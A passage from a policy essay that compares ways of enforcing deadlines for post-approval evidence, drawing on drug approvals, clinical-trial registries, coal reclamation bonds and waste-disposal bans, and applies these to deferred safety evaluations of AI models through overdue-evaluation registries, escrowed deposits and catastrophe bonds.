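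The 33 conversions took a median of three years and an average of four. The cancer drug Sutent converted in about six months because its main trial was already running when the Commission authorised it. These figures make conversion look faster than it is, because they leave out every drug that was still waiting. Urroz-Elizalde, Moraga-Alapont and colleagues (2026) accounted for waiting drugs in *Conditional approval of oncology medicines in Europe (2017–2022)*, which followed 26 cancer drugs until March 2025 and estimated a median of 4.46 years until conversion or withdrawal. Ten had converted and 14 were still conditional. The other two, Blenrep and a lung cancer drug whose maker had asked to withdraw it, were no longer authorised.

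Four of the 14 authorisations that were still conditional had passed the last due date set when they were granted, one of them by three years. The companies were not necessarily late, because a company may have delivered its study on time and then received a new obligation, or the committee may still have been reading the report. But the original date had no visible effect on whether the drug could stay on sale.

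The one-year term may be part of the problem. In the cancer group, the median time from authorisation to the last due date was almost four years, so a typical drug needed three renewals before its final study was due. Officials could hardly refuse those renewals for lack of evidence that was not yet due. Renewal becomes routine, and meanwhile more people depend on the drug. Spain's public health system had agreed to pay for 22 of the 26 drugs by December 2025, after a median wait of 2.38 years, well before there was a final answer on most of the drugs.

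Manellari and colleagues suggest one-year renewals for the first two years and two-year renewals after that, with closer monitoring of the trials, because annual paperwork for a mature product is more work for companies and regulators than it is worth. They also think that renewing a conditional authorisation after eight years makes little sense. I agree with their diagnosis, but a longer fixed term would still not match the study's due date. It would be simpler to end the term shortly after that date, as the failed American bill of 2022 would have done.

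The EU's new medicines legislation enters into force on 23 December 2026, according to RAPS's *EU’s new pharmaceutical legislation to enter into force this month* (2026), but EMA's *Reform of the EU pharmaceutical legislation* gives 2028 as the year it starts to apply. Until then, the existing renewal rule covers new conditional authorisations. EMA's committee backed eight of these in 2024 and eight in 2025, according to EMA's *Monthly statistics report* (2026).

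### A late study is safer than a negative one

Lartruvo's maker had until January 2020 to deliver the report of its confirmatory trial, but it told EMA about the preliminary results in January 2019. The trial had 509 patients and found no improvement in survival. By April, EMA's committee had recommended revoking the authorisation, without waiting for the next annual renewal.

The Commission authorised Caprelsa, a thyroid cancer drug, in 2012, and its maker had to check whether it also worked in patients without a particular genetic mutation. The study should have taken 38 months, but after frequent postponements the company did not meet the obligation until 2022. In the meantime, the Commission extended the authorisation to children. Waiting was less risky than it would have been with Lartruvo, because Caprelsa had a good placebo-controlled trial from the start. Even so, Caprelsa's maker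 kept its market despite reporting years late, whereas Lartruvo's maker lost its market within months after reporting early.

Under the renewal test, a negative study can change the committee's view of the benefits and risks, but if the study is missing, the favourable judgement from the original authorisation carries over for another year. A company that suspects its drug doesn't work is therefore better off with a slow trial than a quick one. Outsiders also have trouble telling why a study is late. Manellari and colleagues mention slow recruitment and trials that take longer than a year, but they found that due dates often moved without any public explanation.

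At least one drug, Onsenal, left the European market before its maker had provided the evidence it had promised. Onsenal held a different type of authorisation, though, for drugs whose makers can't be expected to produce full data. A finished study isn't always decisive. Rucaparib, an ovarian cancer drug, moved to an ordinary authorisation in 2022 although a confirmatory trial had found no overall survival advantage over chemotherapy.

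An AI law could treat the two problems separately. If no report arrives by the due date, permission to deploy the model could end automatically, so the developer would gain nothing by withholding a bad result. A short grace period could cover innocent delays.

Evaluators can disagree about what a bad result means, as doctors did about 8 metres of walking distance. A law can't automate the judgement this requires, but it can limit the number of appeals and decide whether the model stays available during them. Keeping the model available, as happened with Translarna, lets the developer profit from every extra round, while withdrawing it harms users whenever the first opinion turns out to be wrong. One compromise would be to allow a single appeal with a fixed end date, after which the permission lapses unless the developer has won.

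## Public registries of overdue clinical trials

A *public status registry* relies on its readers to put pressure on the company, unlike the Japanese and European rules, which put a drug's permission at risk. If the registry holds a due date and a record of what has arrived, a computer can mark a study as overdue the morning after the deadline without an official's sign-off. American law has required sponsors, the companies and universities that run clinical trials, to post results in a public registry since 2007, and outsiders have computed the list of overdue trials since 2018.

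### One year to post the results

The US government runs the registry, ClinicalTrials.gov. According to FDA (2026), the duty to report covers "interventional" studies, in which researchers give people a treatment instead of only observing them. The study must involve an FDA-regulated product and have some link to the United States. The earliest safety trials of drugs and small feasibility studies of devices are exempt.

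Results are due one year after the "primary completion date", when the last participant makes the final visit for measuring the trial's main outcome. A journal article doesn't count, because the law requires results in the registry's own format. A sponsor can get a certificate that delays the deadline by up to two years, according to the Bennett Institute's *About the FDAAA Compliance Tracker*. These certificates are for products or new uses that FDA has not yet approved, and for exceptional circumstances.

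*FDA refuses to be ghosted on clinical trial data*, by the law firm McDermott, lists the penalties. FDA can post a public notice of noncompliance and fine a sponsor up to $10,000 for all violations in one proceeding, and the government can withhold federal grants. If the sponsor hasn't corrected the problem 30 days after a formal notice, it can be fined up to $10,000 for each further day. Inflation adjustments had raised that daily maximum to $12,103 by 2019.

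A sponsor owes the daily fine only if FDA acts, so the fine is not self-executing. The 30 days start only when FDA sends the formal notice. Before that, the agency sends a "pre-notice" inviting the sponsor to fix the problem, then reviews the case again.

### Eight formal notices and no fines

FDA had sent 232 pre-notices since 2013 and eight formal notices since 2021, according to *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t* by the lawyers Wicks and Clissold (2026). FDA's web page *ClinicalTrials.gov* lists the notices in a table, where the column for fines was empty in July 2026. Two of the eight recipients were individual doctors. *FDA prods more than 2,200 companies and universities* (2026), by the campaign group TranspariMED, still reported eight notices and no fines in November.

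Another campaign group, Universities Allied for Essential Medicines, had petitioned for more notices, for fines and for a public list of pre-notices. FDA (2024) granted the petition in part. According to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*, the agency agreed to publish the pre-notices but cited its discretion in declining to commit to fines.

On 30 March 2026, FDA emailed more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials that appeared to lack results, and asked them to comply voluntarily. FDA estimated that 29.6 percent of the trials very likely to fall under the law had no results in the registry. It told the magazine Undark that it had chosen automated email over formal action because case-by-case review takes more resources.

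That review is slow partly because of how Congress wrote the law. TranspariMED explains that FDA has to search each trial's files to establish whether the law applies to that trial.

### FDA's database of studies after approval

FDA has a public database of required drug studies, separate from ClinicalTrials.gov. FDA's *Postmarketing Requirements and Commitments* defines the database's status categories. A study is "pending" if it has not enrolled anyone and its original start date has not passed, "ongoing" if it is on or ahead of its original schedule, and "delayed" if it is behind that schedule.

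Suppose a company promised to enrol its first patient by March 2025 and deliver its final report by December 2027. If nobody has enrolled by April 2025, the study moves from "pending" to "delayed". FDA judges the study by its original timetable, so it generally stays "delayed" until the company submits the final report, even if FDA accepts a new plan with the report due in December 2028 and the company keeps to it.

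Judging delay against the original schedule therefore stops a company from clearing its record by negotiating a later date. But the label "delayed" then covers both companies that are keeping to a revised schedule and companies that have missed every date they set. In a comment on FDA's draft guidance, the trade group Alliance for Regenerative Medicine (2024) pointed out that companies must report their latest revised schedule alongside the original one. A registry that displayed both schedules would let readers distinguish the two kinds of delay.

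FDA can also release a company from a requirement. If it then ordered a redesigned study with new dates, the new entry would presumably start as "pending", and that status would not show the years of earlier delay.

*FDA finds most postmarketing requirements, commitments progressing on schedule* (Eglovitch, 2026) accurately reports that most studies were on time, although nearly a third of the required ones were not. The database's totals can sound reassuring, and they put little pressure on any one company because they don't name it.

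### An outside tracker that counts the fines

A team at the University of Oxford, now called the Bennett Institute, built a tool that names the sponsors of overdue trials. The Bennett Institute's *FDAAA TrialsTracker Milestones* (2018) dates the tool's launch to 19 February 2018, just after the first trials came due under a detailed rule that had taken the government almost a decade to write.

TrialsTracker downloads the registry's data and infers which trials the law covers because, according to the Bennett Institute, the registry's managers have this information but don't publish it. The software then adds a year to each primary completion date and allows 30 more days for processing before it lists a trial as overdue. If a trial has a certificate of delay, the software assumes the full two years.

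The tool also calculates the largest fine FDA could have imposed, at the 2018 rate of $11,569 a day. It assumes that FDA sent its notice the day after the deadline. If a trial finished on 1 March 2024, its results were due on 1 March 2025, and the fine would start to accrue 30 days later. By the end of March 2026, the tool would show a possible fine of about $4.2 million for the sponsor.

The Bennett Institute's *FDAAA TrialsTracker* (2019) estimates that strict enforcement could have brought in more than $500 million within six months of the launch and more than $2 billion within a year. Nobody owed this money, because FDA had not sent the notices.

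### Two in five on time

The tracker's builders used the same method for a 2020 cohort study in The Lancet, *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre). They started with all 316,342 trials in the registry on 16 September 2019. They removed those the law did not cover, those not yet due and those with a certificate of delay, and excluded doubtful cases to avoid accusing anyone wrongly. That left 4,209 trials.

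Sponsors had posted results on time for 1,722 of the trials, or 40.9 percent. Including late reports, 63.8 percent had results, and the other 1,523 trials had none. Trials sponsored by the US government had the lowest on-time rate, at 31.4 percent. After adjustment for other differences, companies had about three times the odds of reporting on time compared with universities and other non-government sponsors. The quarter of sponsors with the most registered trials had almost twelve times the odds of the quarter with the fewest.

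Sponsors posted far more results as the due date approached, although the FDA had never fined anyone. That suggests a clear date has some effect even when fines aren't imposed. The increase was strongest among companies, but their overdue trials were more likely to stay unreported than those of universities or the government.

Later counts suggest better reporting. TrialsTracker data retrieved by the consumer group Public Citizen in October 2023 showed that 77.7 percent of 19,429 trials had reported results, though this may include late reports. In 2026 an independent tracker, presumably TrialsTracker, put the share of trials with missing results at 21.5 percent, while FDA put it at 29.6 percent. The two figures may differ because a federal court extended the reporting requirement to older trials in February 2020. According to *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities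 on ClinicalTrials.gov*, TrialsTracker did not take the ruling into account at the time.

The rise from 64 to 78 percent doesn't show that sponsors became more punctual, because late reports had much more time to arrive. In September 2019 no trial in the cohort had been due for more than about 20 months, while by October 2023 the oldest had been due for almost six years. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* found that, of 1,091 trials completed between 2014 and 2017, 58 percent had results in some public form within two years and 81 percent within five. Only 46 percent had results in a registry, though the law did not necessarily cover all the trials.

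### Does publicity change what sponsors do?

TrialsTracker's effect can't be measured with a clean before-and-after comparison, because the site went online just as the first trials came due. Earlier studies found much lower reporting rates, including one from 2015 that found 13.4 percent on time and 38.3 percent overall, but they included trials that the law did not cover. The detailed rule, the new registry fields and the tracker also arrived within about a year of each other. DeVito and colleagues found that the on-time share stopped improving in July 2018, five months after the launch, and stayed flat for the next fourteen months. The Bennett Institute says many sponsors reported using the tracker, so it probably helped some of them, but not enough to change the overall rate.

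In 2018 the Oxford team found that sponsors had complied with a similar European rule for 49.5 percent of trials, and it also put a tracker for European trials online. Campaigners published lists of universities with missing results, and British members of Parliament took up the issue. Bruckner reports in *European institutions risk steep FDA fines over unreported clinical trial results* that some institutions now have excellent records on the European registry but don't routinely post results on the American one.

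In October 2020, the thirty British universities with the most funding from the Medical Research Council had also failed to post results on the American registry for about 90 percent of their due trials. Only four of the 1,468 trials without results fell under the American law.

Comparing one institution's behaviour on two registries rules out differences in skill or size between sponsors as an explanation. It can't isolate the effect of publicity, because the European registry had both public pressure and rules. The comparison suggests that any effect is narrow, since universities worked on the registry that people were asking about and did not extend the habit to the other one.

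There is better evidence that a direct letter from the regulator works. RAPS's *FDA could do more to enforce ClinicalTrials.gov* reports on a study by Ramachandran and colleagues of 57 pre-notices, which found that sponsors took a median of 22 days to submit the missing information. The study had no control group, and FDA may have picked sponsors that were easy to persuade. Still, these trials were already overdue, and it is unlikely that so many sponsors were about to report anyway. FDA had not yet started publishing its pre-notices, so the sponsors were responding to a private warning backed by a possible fine, not to public shame.

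FDA sent all of the March 2026 emails on the same day. If it had sent them in two randomly chosen batches, it could have measured the effect of a reminder by comparing the groups before contacting the second. Bruckner, who founded TranspariMED, expects hundreds of missing results to appear, while the law professor Christopher Morten worried that the effort would be "more symbolic than substantive". TranspariMED plans to obtain the list of recipients and check how many have posted results.

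Whether publicity works also depends on why a sponsor is late. Marty Makary, then FDA commissioner, accused companies of suppressing unfavourable results. In Wicks and Clissold's experience, the usual causes are missed deadlines, staff turnover, unclear responsibility and sponsors that no longer exist. A public list can help a university that has lost track of a trial, but a company hiding a bad result may prefer to be listed as overdue because publishing would harm it more.

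### How AI companies respond to published findings

Nobody has run a registry of overdue AI evaluations long enough for anyone to study it. The closest evidence is the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which Stephen Casper and three colleagues published on 18 November 2026. They asked whether AI companies act when outsiders publish evidence of a risk.

The researchers collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models. The researchers kept the 211 adverse findings that came from actual tests, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and described a possible hazard by the standards of the developers' own safety policies. Of these, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk.

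For each finding, the team looked for a specific and proportionate response, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. A response counted only if the company had publicly documented it and attributed it to the finding. The team found no such response for 154 of the 179 findings, or 86 percent. The researchers also found that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one of those cases involved binding action.

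The study shows that a reader of the public record usually can't tell whether a company has dealt with a serious finding. The 86 percent may overstate the share of risks that companies ignored, because the study would count quiet fixes, and fixes made in the next model without crediting the people who found the problem, as no response. The study also doesn't compare published findings with ones that outsiders reported privately, so it can't show how many of the 25 documented responses happened because of publicity.

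These findings also came with no duty or deadline to respond. Missing its own promised date is more awkward for a developer than staying silent about someone else's report, so a registry of missed promises might get more response than the Belfer figures suggest.

The evidence on public grading is also mixed. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades AI companies on safety, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller safety frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached. Some of the frameworks still lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. The timing suggests that the legal deadlines mattered more than the grades, although the companies faced both at once.

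### A date, a keeper and readers with power

The trial registries suggest that an AI registry needs to keep the original due date visible. On ClinicalTrials.gov, the deadline runs from a completion date that the sponsor supplies. The sponsor may use an anticipated date until it knows the real one, so a sponsor that reports a later finish also gets a later deadline. FDA has a better practice, which is to judge a study by its first schedule. An AI registry could do the same and show any revision beside the first date. It would also need to be updated as soon as a date passes. FDA's database depends on annual reports, and a developer could launch a model and replace it between two of them.

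Someone other than the developer should keep the list of overdue evaluations, and should publish enough for others to check it. Oxford's researchers have to guess which clinical trials the law covers, although the registry's managers know. An AI registry could avoid this by stating, on the day of release, which evaluations the developer must complete. Outsiders could then recompute the overdue list, which would make it harder for a keeper under political pressure to leave out a powerful company. The list of developers in the FRONTIER Act, one of the 2026 proposals for US federal law, could be a starting point for the registry.

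Finally, some of the readers need a way to act on what they see. A watchdog can file a formal complaint about a missed promise, as the Midas Project did with OpenAI, but it then has to wait for an official to respond. A large customer, such as a bank or a government department, could act without waiting if its contract let it stop paying for a model once the registry had shown an evaluation as overdue for 30 days. Individual users are less likely to check a registry, and a developer with a very popular product could probably withstand their disapproval.

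## Bonds, escrow and price cuts that put money at risk in advance

Sponsors with missing trial results have paid no fines so far, because FDA would have to bring a case against each of them. An escrowed penalty avoids most of that work, since the developer hands over the money in advance and gets it back only by delivering the evaluation on time. If the regulator does nothing about a late evaluation, the developer still doesn't have its money, whereas it would keep the money if the penalty were a fine.

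The deposit on a glass bottle works the same way. Nobody has to catch people littering, because customers must return the bottle to get their deposit back. American coal regulators hold deposits worth billions of dollars, but for years they accepted promises instead from some of the largest companies.

### A bond against the worst case

In *A flexible assurance bonding system for improved environmental management*, Costanza and Perrings (1990) proposed that firms post a bond before doing anything that might damage the environment. The bond would equal the best current estimate of the largest damage the activity could cause, and would earn interest in an escrow account. The firm would get it back, with part of the interest, only if it proved that the damage had not occurred or would not occur. If there was damage, the money would pay for repairs and compensation.

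Under ordinary liability, the public has to show that a firm caused harm, so scientific uncertainty helps the firm. An assurance bond holds the firm's money while that uncertainty lasts, which gives the firm a reason to pay for research that could reduce it, such as a deferred evaluation.

Cornwell and Costanza (1994), in *An experimental analysis of the effectiveness of an environmental assurance bonding system*, tested environmental bonds in a computer game. Each player managed a company for 60 simulated years, choosing how much to produce and how much to spend on reducing waste. At first, players paid for environmental damage after it happened, in amounts that varied at random to represent uncertain detection and legal costs. Between years 20 and 40, the game switched to a bond paid in advance. In preliminary results, players earned more profit per unit of waste under the bond. Because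 the bond always came second, practice may explain part of the improvement. Real companies would also lobby for a smaller bond, which players could not do.

*Limits to Environmental Bonds* (Shogren, Herriges and Govindasamy, 1991) draws on earlier economic research on workers who post a bond and lose it if they shirk. It identifies three limits: moral hazard, liquidity constraints and legal restrictions. Moral hazard can affect whoever holds the bond. An employer who keeps forfeited bonds can profit by accusing honest workers, and an agency that kept forfeited AI deposits would face the same temptation. A law could remove that temptation by sending the money to a fund the agency doesn't control. Liquidity constraints can prevent even a careful firm from raising the cash. Legal restrictions are a reason to put the forfeiture in a statute, because common-law courts may refuse to enforce a contractual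 penalty far larger than the loss.

A bond large enough to cover the worst harm a frontier AI model could do would hardly work, because that harm might cost more than the developer owns and nobody can estimate it well. A deposit against missed deadlines can be much smaller, because it only has to exceed what the developer gains by being late.

### Coal-mine reclamation bonds

A 1977 law requires American coal companies to restore the land they mine by refilling the pits, replacing the soil and replanting. They must post a bond before they start digging. The regulator is usually a state agency, supervised by the federal Office of Surface Mining.

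The Code of Federal Regulations' *Bond and Insurance Requirements for Surface Coal Mining and Reclamation Operations* requires a mining company's bond to be large enough for the regulator to finish restoring the land if the company doesn't, and at least $10,000 per permit. The regulator sets the amount based on the terrain, geology, water and prospects for replanting, and adjusts it when the mined area or the expected cost of restoration changes. GAO's *Coal Mine Reclamation* (2018), a report by Congress's audit agency, says Wyoming reduced one mine's bond by almost $35 million in 2017 because fuel had become cheaper and the mine could share equipment with a neighbour.

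The company gets its money back in stages. It can recover 60 percent once it has refilled and regraded the land, and more once plants are growing. It can recover the rest only after it has shown for five years, or ten in dry regions, that the new vegetation survives. With a $10 million bond, it could recover $6 million after regrading but might wait ten years or more for the last part. To get money back at any stage, the company has to apply, advertise its application in a local newspaper for four weeks and pass an inspection.

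Forfeiture is less automatic. When a company breaks the terms of its permit, the regulator has to send a notice with reasons, explain how the company can still avoid forfeiture, and allow time for any appeal. By default, then, the money stays locked up after a breach, and neither the company can use it nor can anyone spend it on the mine. The rule for letters of credit, in which a bank promises to pay on demand, comes closer to a self-executing consequence. Where the site needs continuous cover, the regulator must collect the money if the company hasn't replaced the letter at least 30 days before it expires.

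Mining companies forfeited more than 450 bonds between July 2007 and June 2016. GAO reports that the money was enough to restore the land in about 52 percent of cases and too little in about 22 percent. In the other 26 percent, regulators did not yet know. Bonds fell short when, for example, a company departed from its mining plan or caused unexpected water pollution.

Regulators find it hard to collect more money late in a mine's life. The operator of one Utah mine stopped mining in 2012 and filed for bankruptcy in 2013. In 2014, Utah's regulator recalculated the mine's costs and asked for another $195,000 on top of the $445,000 bond it held. The company never paid the extra amount. The regulator later took the original bond, which it expected to be enough after all.

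### Companies that guaranteed themselves

Regulators held $10.2 billion in coal bonds in 2017, but only $1.2 billion of that was collateral such as cash, securities or letters of credit. Another $7.8 billion was in surety bonds, where a coal company pays a specialist firm to guarantee its obligations. The remaining $1.2 billion was in self-bonds, where a coal company promises to pay without depositing anything.

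A surety bond puts the surety company's money at risk. The surety may demand collateral from the coal company, but often not much. Cloud Peak Energy put up collateral worth 15 percent of the value of its bonds in 2016 and 5.5 percent a year later, according to *Now Is the Time to End Self-Bonding* (Cohn, 2018), a report for a network of community groups in the western states.

To qualify for a self-bond, a company needs five years in business and either a credit rating of A or better, a tangible net worth of at least $10 million, or fixed assets in the United States of at least $20 million. The last two options also limit the company's debt. A company's self-bonds can't exceed a quarter of its tangible net worth in the United States. When federal officials wrote these rules in 1983, they noted that some companies were financially sound enough that bankruptcy was unlikely.

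The self-bonding rules let regulators judge a subsidiary without looking at its parent. Cohn reports that Arch Coal and Peabody Energy used subsidiaries to guarantee their self-bonds although the parents did not qualify. The subsidiaries were also collateral for the parents' debts, so parents and subsidiaries went bankrupt together.

Alpha Natural Resources, Arch and Peabody, the three largest American coal companies, filed for bankruptcy between August 2015 and April 2016. Estimates of their self-bonds range from about $2 billion, according to the Office of Surface Mining, to roughly $3.6 billion, which Insurance Journal (2016) took from securities filings. Cohn counted $2.3 billion, made up of about $1.2 billion from Peabody, $655 million from Alpha and $486 million from Arch.

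A company that no longer qualifies to self-bond has 90 days to post another kind of bond, and if it doesn't, it must eventually stop mining. In 2015 Wyoming decided that Alpha no longer qualified and ordered it to replace a $411 million self-bond, but Alpha went into bankruptcy without doing so. Wyoming let it keep mining in exchange for a priority claim of $61 million, about 15 percent of the missing bond, if the company was liquidated. Officials thought a working mine was more likely than a closed one to pay for its own restoration. They may well have been right, but by then Wyoming could enforce the rule only by cutting off the income that would pay for the work. Alpha replaced the bond about 17 months after the order.

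Taxpayers did not have to pay, as had been feared. All three companies agreed to replace their self-bonds as they left bankruptcy, mostly with surety bonds. In the four western states that Cohn examined, self-bonds fell from about $2.6 billion in 2015 to $577 million in early 2018. Peabody's financial adviser told the bankruptcy court that surety bonds would cost less than management had assumed, so even a company in serious trouble could afford a real guarantee.

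GAO recommended in 2018 that Congress consider ending self-bonds for coal, and reported that Congress had not done so as of February 2026. Large AI developers could ask for a similar exemption from posting a deposit, and their finances might look excellent on the day they signed. The exemption would defeat the purpose of the deposit, because a regulator would again have to pursue the company for the money.

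### Lower drug prices until the study is finished

A buyer can also pay less for a product until its maker delivers the evidence. Medicaid, the American public insurance programme for people with low incomes, must cover almost every FDA-approved drug whose maker joins its rebate scheme. The maker of a brand-name drug generally pays back at least 23.1 percent of the drug's average price.

States objected to paying high prices for drugs with unconfirmed benefits, such as Exondys 51, a muscular dystrophy drug that costs about $300,000 a year. FDA granted it accelerated approval in 2016. Its maker, Sarepta, agreed to complete the confirmatory trial in 2020 but did not start it until July of that year.

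*Addressing High-Cost Specialty Drugs* (2021), a report by MACPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicaid, recommended a higher minimum rebate for drugs with accelerated approval. The higher rate would apply until the company finished its confirmatory trial and FDA granted full approval. If the trial was still unfinished after a set number of years, such as five, a second increase would apply, but only to drugs whose prices had risen faster than inflation.

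The commission left the amounts to Congress. The Congressional Budget Office based its cost estimate on a rise of ten percentage points in the minimum rebate, and MACPAC reported that federal spending would fall by up to $1 billion over five years. On $100 million of Medicaid sales, that increase would raise the minimum rebate from $23.1 million to $33.1 million.

The higher rebate would continue until FDA granted full approval, so nobody would have to find the company at fault. It would also grow with sales, unlike a capped fine. But a company on schedule would also pay the main increase from the day of initial approval, so the rebate is closer to a discount for missing evidence than a penalty for lateness. It would do little to hurry a company that expected its trial to fail, because that company would keep about $67 million of each $100 million in sales while the trial continued and might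 keep nothing afterwards.

Before the commission voted, the Partnership to Fight Chronic Disease and other organisations warned in a letter, *MACPAC Considerations on Accelerated Approval Drugs* (2021), that the rebate could undermine access to medicines and continued innovation. MACPAC thought access might improve if cheaper drugs led states to relax their restrictions, though it agreed that too large a rebate could discourage drug development. In October 2021, Citeline's *MACPAC ‘Undeterred’ By Lukewarm Reception Of Accelerated Drug Approval Recommendation* reported little enthusiasm for the plan. Congress tightened the rules on accelerated approval in December 2022 but did not adopt the higher rebate.

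Japan did change how it prices conditionally approved cell and gene therapies. In August 2024, weeks after the refusal of HeartSheet, the council that advises the health ministry on prices called for a rethink of their insurance coverage. Pharma Japan reported that in November 2025 the council backed halving the "profit coefficient" for these products, and that in January 2026 Japan set new pricing rules, starting with Elevidys. The coefficient affects the profit that officials allow when they calculate a price from a product's costs. For a hypothetical product with costs of 80 and an allowed profit of 20, halving the profit would lower the price from 100 to 90.

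FIRM, an industry group for regenerative medicine, warned in February 2026 that the change could discourage research. A lower price makes a conditional approval less attractive, but it gives the company a reason to finish its study only if the price can rise again after full approval.

Governments don't generally set the price of AI models, but they are large customers and could sign contracts that let them pay less for a model until its deferred evaluation arrives.

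### Sizing a deposit for an AI developer

A company that cares only about money will delay an evaluation if

gain from delay > penalty × chance of paying it.

Anthropic's November 2026 securities filing reports third-quarter revenue of $17 billion, or about $185 million a day. A $1 million fine, the maximum for one violation of California's frontier AI law, equals about eight minutes of that revenue. The FDA's $15.1 million maximum for a continuing violation equals about two hours. If regulators collected only one fine in ten, the $1 million fine would deter the company no more than a $100,000 fine that was sure to be collected, which is less than a minute of revenue.

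Anthropic would gain less from a delay than the revenue it earns during that time, because most evaluations would not stop a model's sales. The gain can be roughly estimated using invented assumptions. Suppose the overdue evaluation covers a model that brings in half of Anthropic's revenue, and 40 cents of each dollar remains after the cost of running it. If a bad result forced Anthropic to withdraw the model, it would lose about $3.3 billion over 90 days. If Anthropic thought a bad result had a 10 percent chance, a 90-day delay would be worth about $333 million to it.

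The deposit must at least equal that gain divided by the chance of forfeiture. The table shows the minimum deposit for a 90-day delay.

| Developer's estimate of the chance of a bad result | Forfeiture certain | Chance of forfeiture 0.5 | Chance of forfeiture 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | $333 million | $665 million | $3.3 billion |
| 50 percent | $1.7 billion | $3.3 billion | $16.6 billion |
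| 100 percent | $3.3 billion | $6.7 billion | $33.3 billion |

The first figure is less than two days of Anthropic's revenue, and the last is about six months of it. The law most needs to deter developers that already expect a bad result, and deterring them takes the largest deposit. If officials also grant extensions easily, no deposit that a legislature is likely to demand would be enough.

Making forfeiture more certain is cheaper than making the deposit larger, especially for developers that meet their deadlines. Suppose a company could earn five percentage points more on its money elsewhere than in escrow. Even if it met every deadline, locking up $333 million for a year would cost it about $17 million, and locking up $3.3 billion would cost about $166 million.

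Officials may also find it easier to let a developer forfeit a deposit than to suspend its model, because users can keep using the model and fewer people have a reason to ask for an override. Wyoming faced a harder choice because it was demanding money from a company that was running out of it. Collecting the deposit before release avoids this problem.

### Objections to deposits

A developer might treat the deposit as the price of being late. Paying it would not make the public safe, because the figures in the table are based on the developer's gain, not the harm an untested model could do. Losing the whole deposit at once would also leave the developer with no further reason to hurry. The law could instead take the deposit in daily instalments. A $333 million deposit spread over 90 days would cost the developer $3.7 million for each day of delay, so finishing on day 40 would still save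 $185 million. After day 90 the deposit would be gone, and the law would need another consequence.

A fixed deposit could shut out small firms, but the deposit could instead be set as a share of revenue. Under the assumptions above, the $333 million is 2 percent of the developer's revenue over the 90 days. For a start-up with $20 million a year in revenue, 2 percent of 90 days' revenue would be about $100,000. Some 2026 proposals for US federal law scale penalties to revenue in a similar way. But revenue is a poor guide to danger, since a start-up with few customers could release a dangerous model, and a developer that gives its model away may earn nothing from it.

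A surety bond would let a small firm pay a fee instead of putting up the full amount in cash. The surety company would have a reason to check whether the firm was likely to finish on time. It might charge a lot at first, because it would have little history to estimate the risk from.

Someone must still certify that the developer has missed its deadline. This can be almost clerical if the only question is whether the report is late. The escrow agent could have a standing instruction to pay the money into a named fund on 2 June unless an independent evaluator has confirmed by 1 June that the report arrived. The agent would check a document and a date, as a bank does with a letter of credit.

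The evaluator would have to decide whether the report describes a serious test, which is a harder question. An evaluator that the developer chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient, so someone else should appoint the evaluator. To protect a developer that reports on time from a slow evaluator, the law could freeze the money while the evaluator reads the report. Unlike Translarna's maker, a developer that prolonged the argument would then go longer without its money.

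### AI catastrophe bonds

AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) also proposes putting money at risk in advance, through catastrophe bonds like those insurers already use for hurricanes and earthquakes. The bonds would pay out if an AI system caused a disaster of a defined kind, not if an evaluation was late. Investors would put money into a separate legal entity, and the AI developer would pay them a yearly return for bearing the risk. If such a disaster occurred, the money would go towards the damage and the investors would lose some or all of it.

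The article estimates that developers would have to pay investors 10 to 14 percent a year. At that rate, five large developers paying about $10 million each could support $350 million to $500 million of cover. That is close to the smallest deposit in the table, but the money would belong to investors. A developer whose evaluation was a year overdue would lose none of it if no disaster happened.

The yearly payment could put some pressure on late developers, because the proposal would add a surcharge based on an independent index of each developer's safety practices, and the index could count overdue evaluations. The pressure would be weak at the suggested scale, since the whole $10 million equals about 78 minutes of Anthropic's revenue. The article's suggestion for handling disputes would be more useful for deposits. A measurable technical failure would move money into escrow at once, and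 the final payment would wait until a court confirmed liability. A missed due date is easier to measure than a technical failure, so a law could freeze a developer's deposit the same day and leave disputes about the excuse for later.

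## Automatic bans and expiry dates for hazardous waste, pesticides and TikTok

A deposit puts a company's money at risk on a fixed date. Some laws instead make the activity itself illegal on a fixed date, and three of them had very different results. American regulators finished their hazardous-waste rules close to schedule after Congress threatened to close the landfills. European pesticides stayed legal for years after their approvals should have expired. Even though the Supreme Court had just upheld the law against TikTok, the app went offline for only a few hours and then operated in the United States for another year.

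### Landfills that would close unless the rules were ready

In 1976 Congress gave the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) 18 months to write rules for hazardous waste. EPA published the main ones in 1980, after a lawsuit, and others in 1982. Federal agencies missed more than 1,400 statutory deadlines between 1995 and 2014, over half of those Congress set. Companies can usually carry on as before while an agency is late, so they have little reason to complain.

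In *The Hazardous and Solid Waste Amendments of 1984*, Congress sorted the wastes that EPA already regulated into five groups and gave each a date between November 1986 and May 1990. After that date, companies could put the waste in the ground only if they had treated it to an EPA standard. If EPA had not set a standard by then, the law generally banned land disposal of that waste altogether. EPA could exempt a site if it was reasonably certain that the waste would not leak out. It could also postpone a ban by up to two years if the country had too little capacity to treat the waste.

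Lawyers call a clause of this kind a *hammer*, which *Statutory Hammers* (Lipton, 2026) describes as a strong default rule that takes effect if an agency doesn't act in time. Suppose a factory sends 1,000 tonnes of solvent waste to a landfill every year, and treatment would cost $400 a tonne, the minimum price of incineration in 1987 according to an article from the Hoover Institution, an American think tank. Under an ordinary deadline, each year of delay at EPA would save the factory $400,000. Under the 1984 law, delay would close the landfill to the factory's waste even if the factory had treated it. A strict standard would then be better for the company than no standard, so it would have a reason to send EPA data and press the agency to finish.

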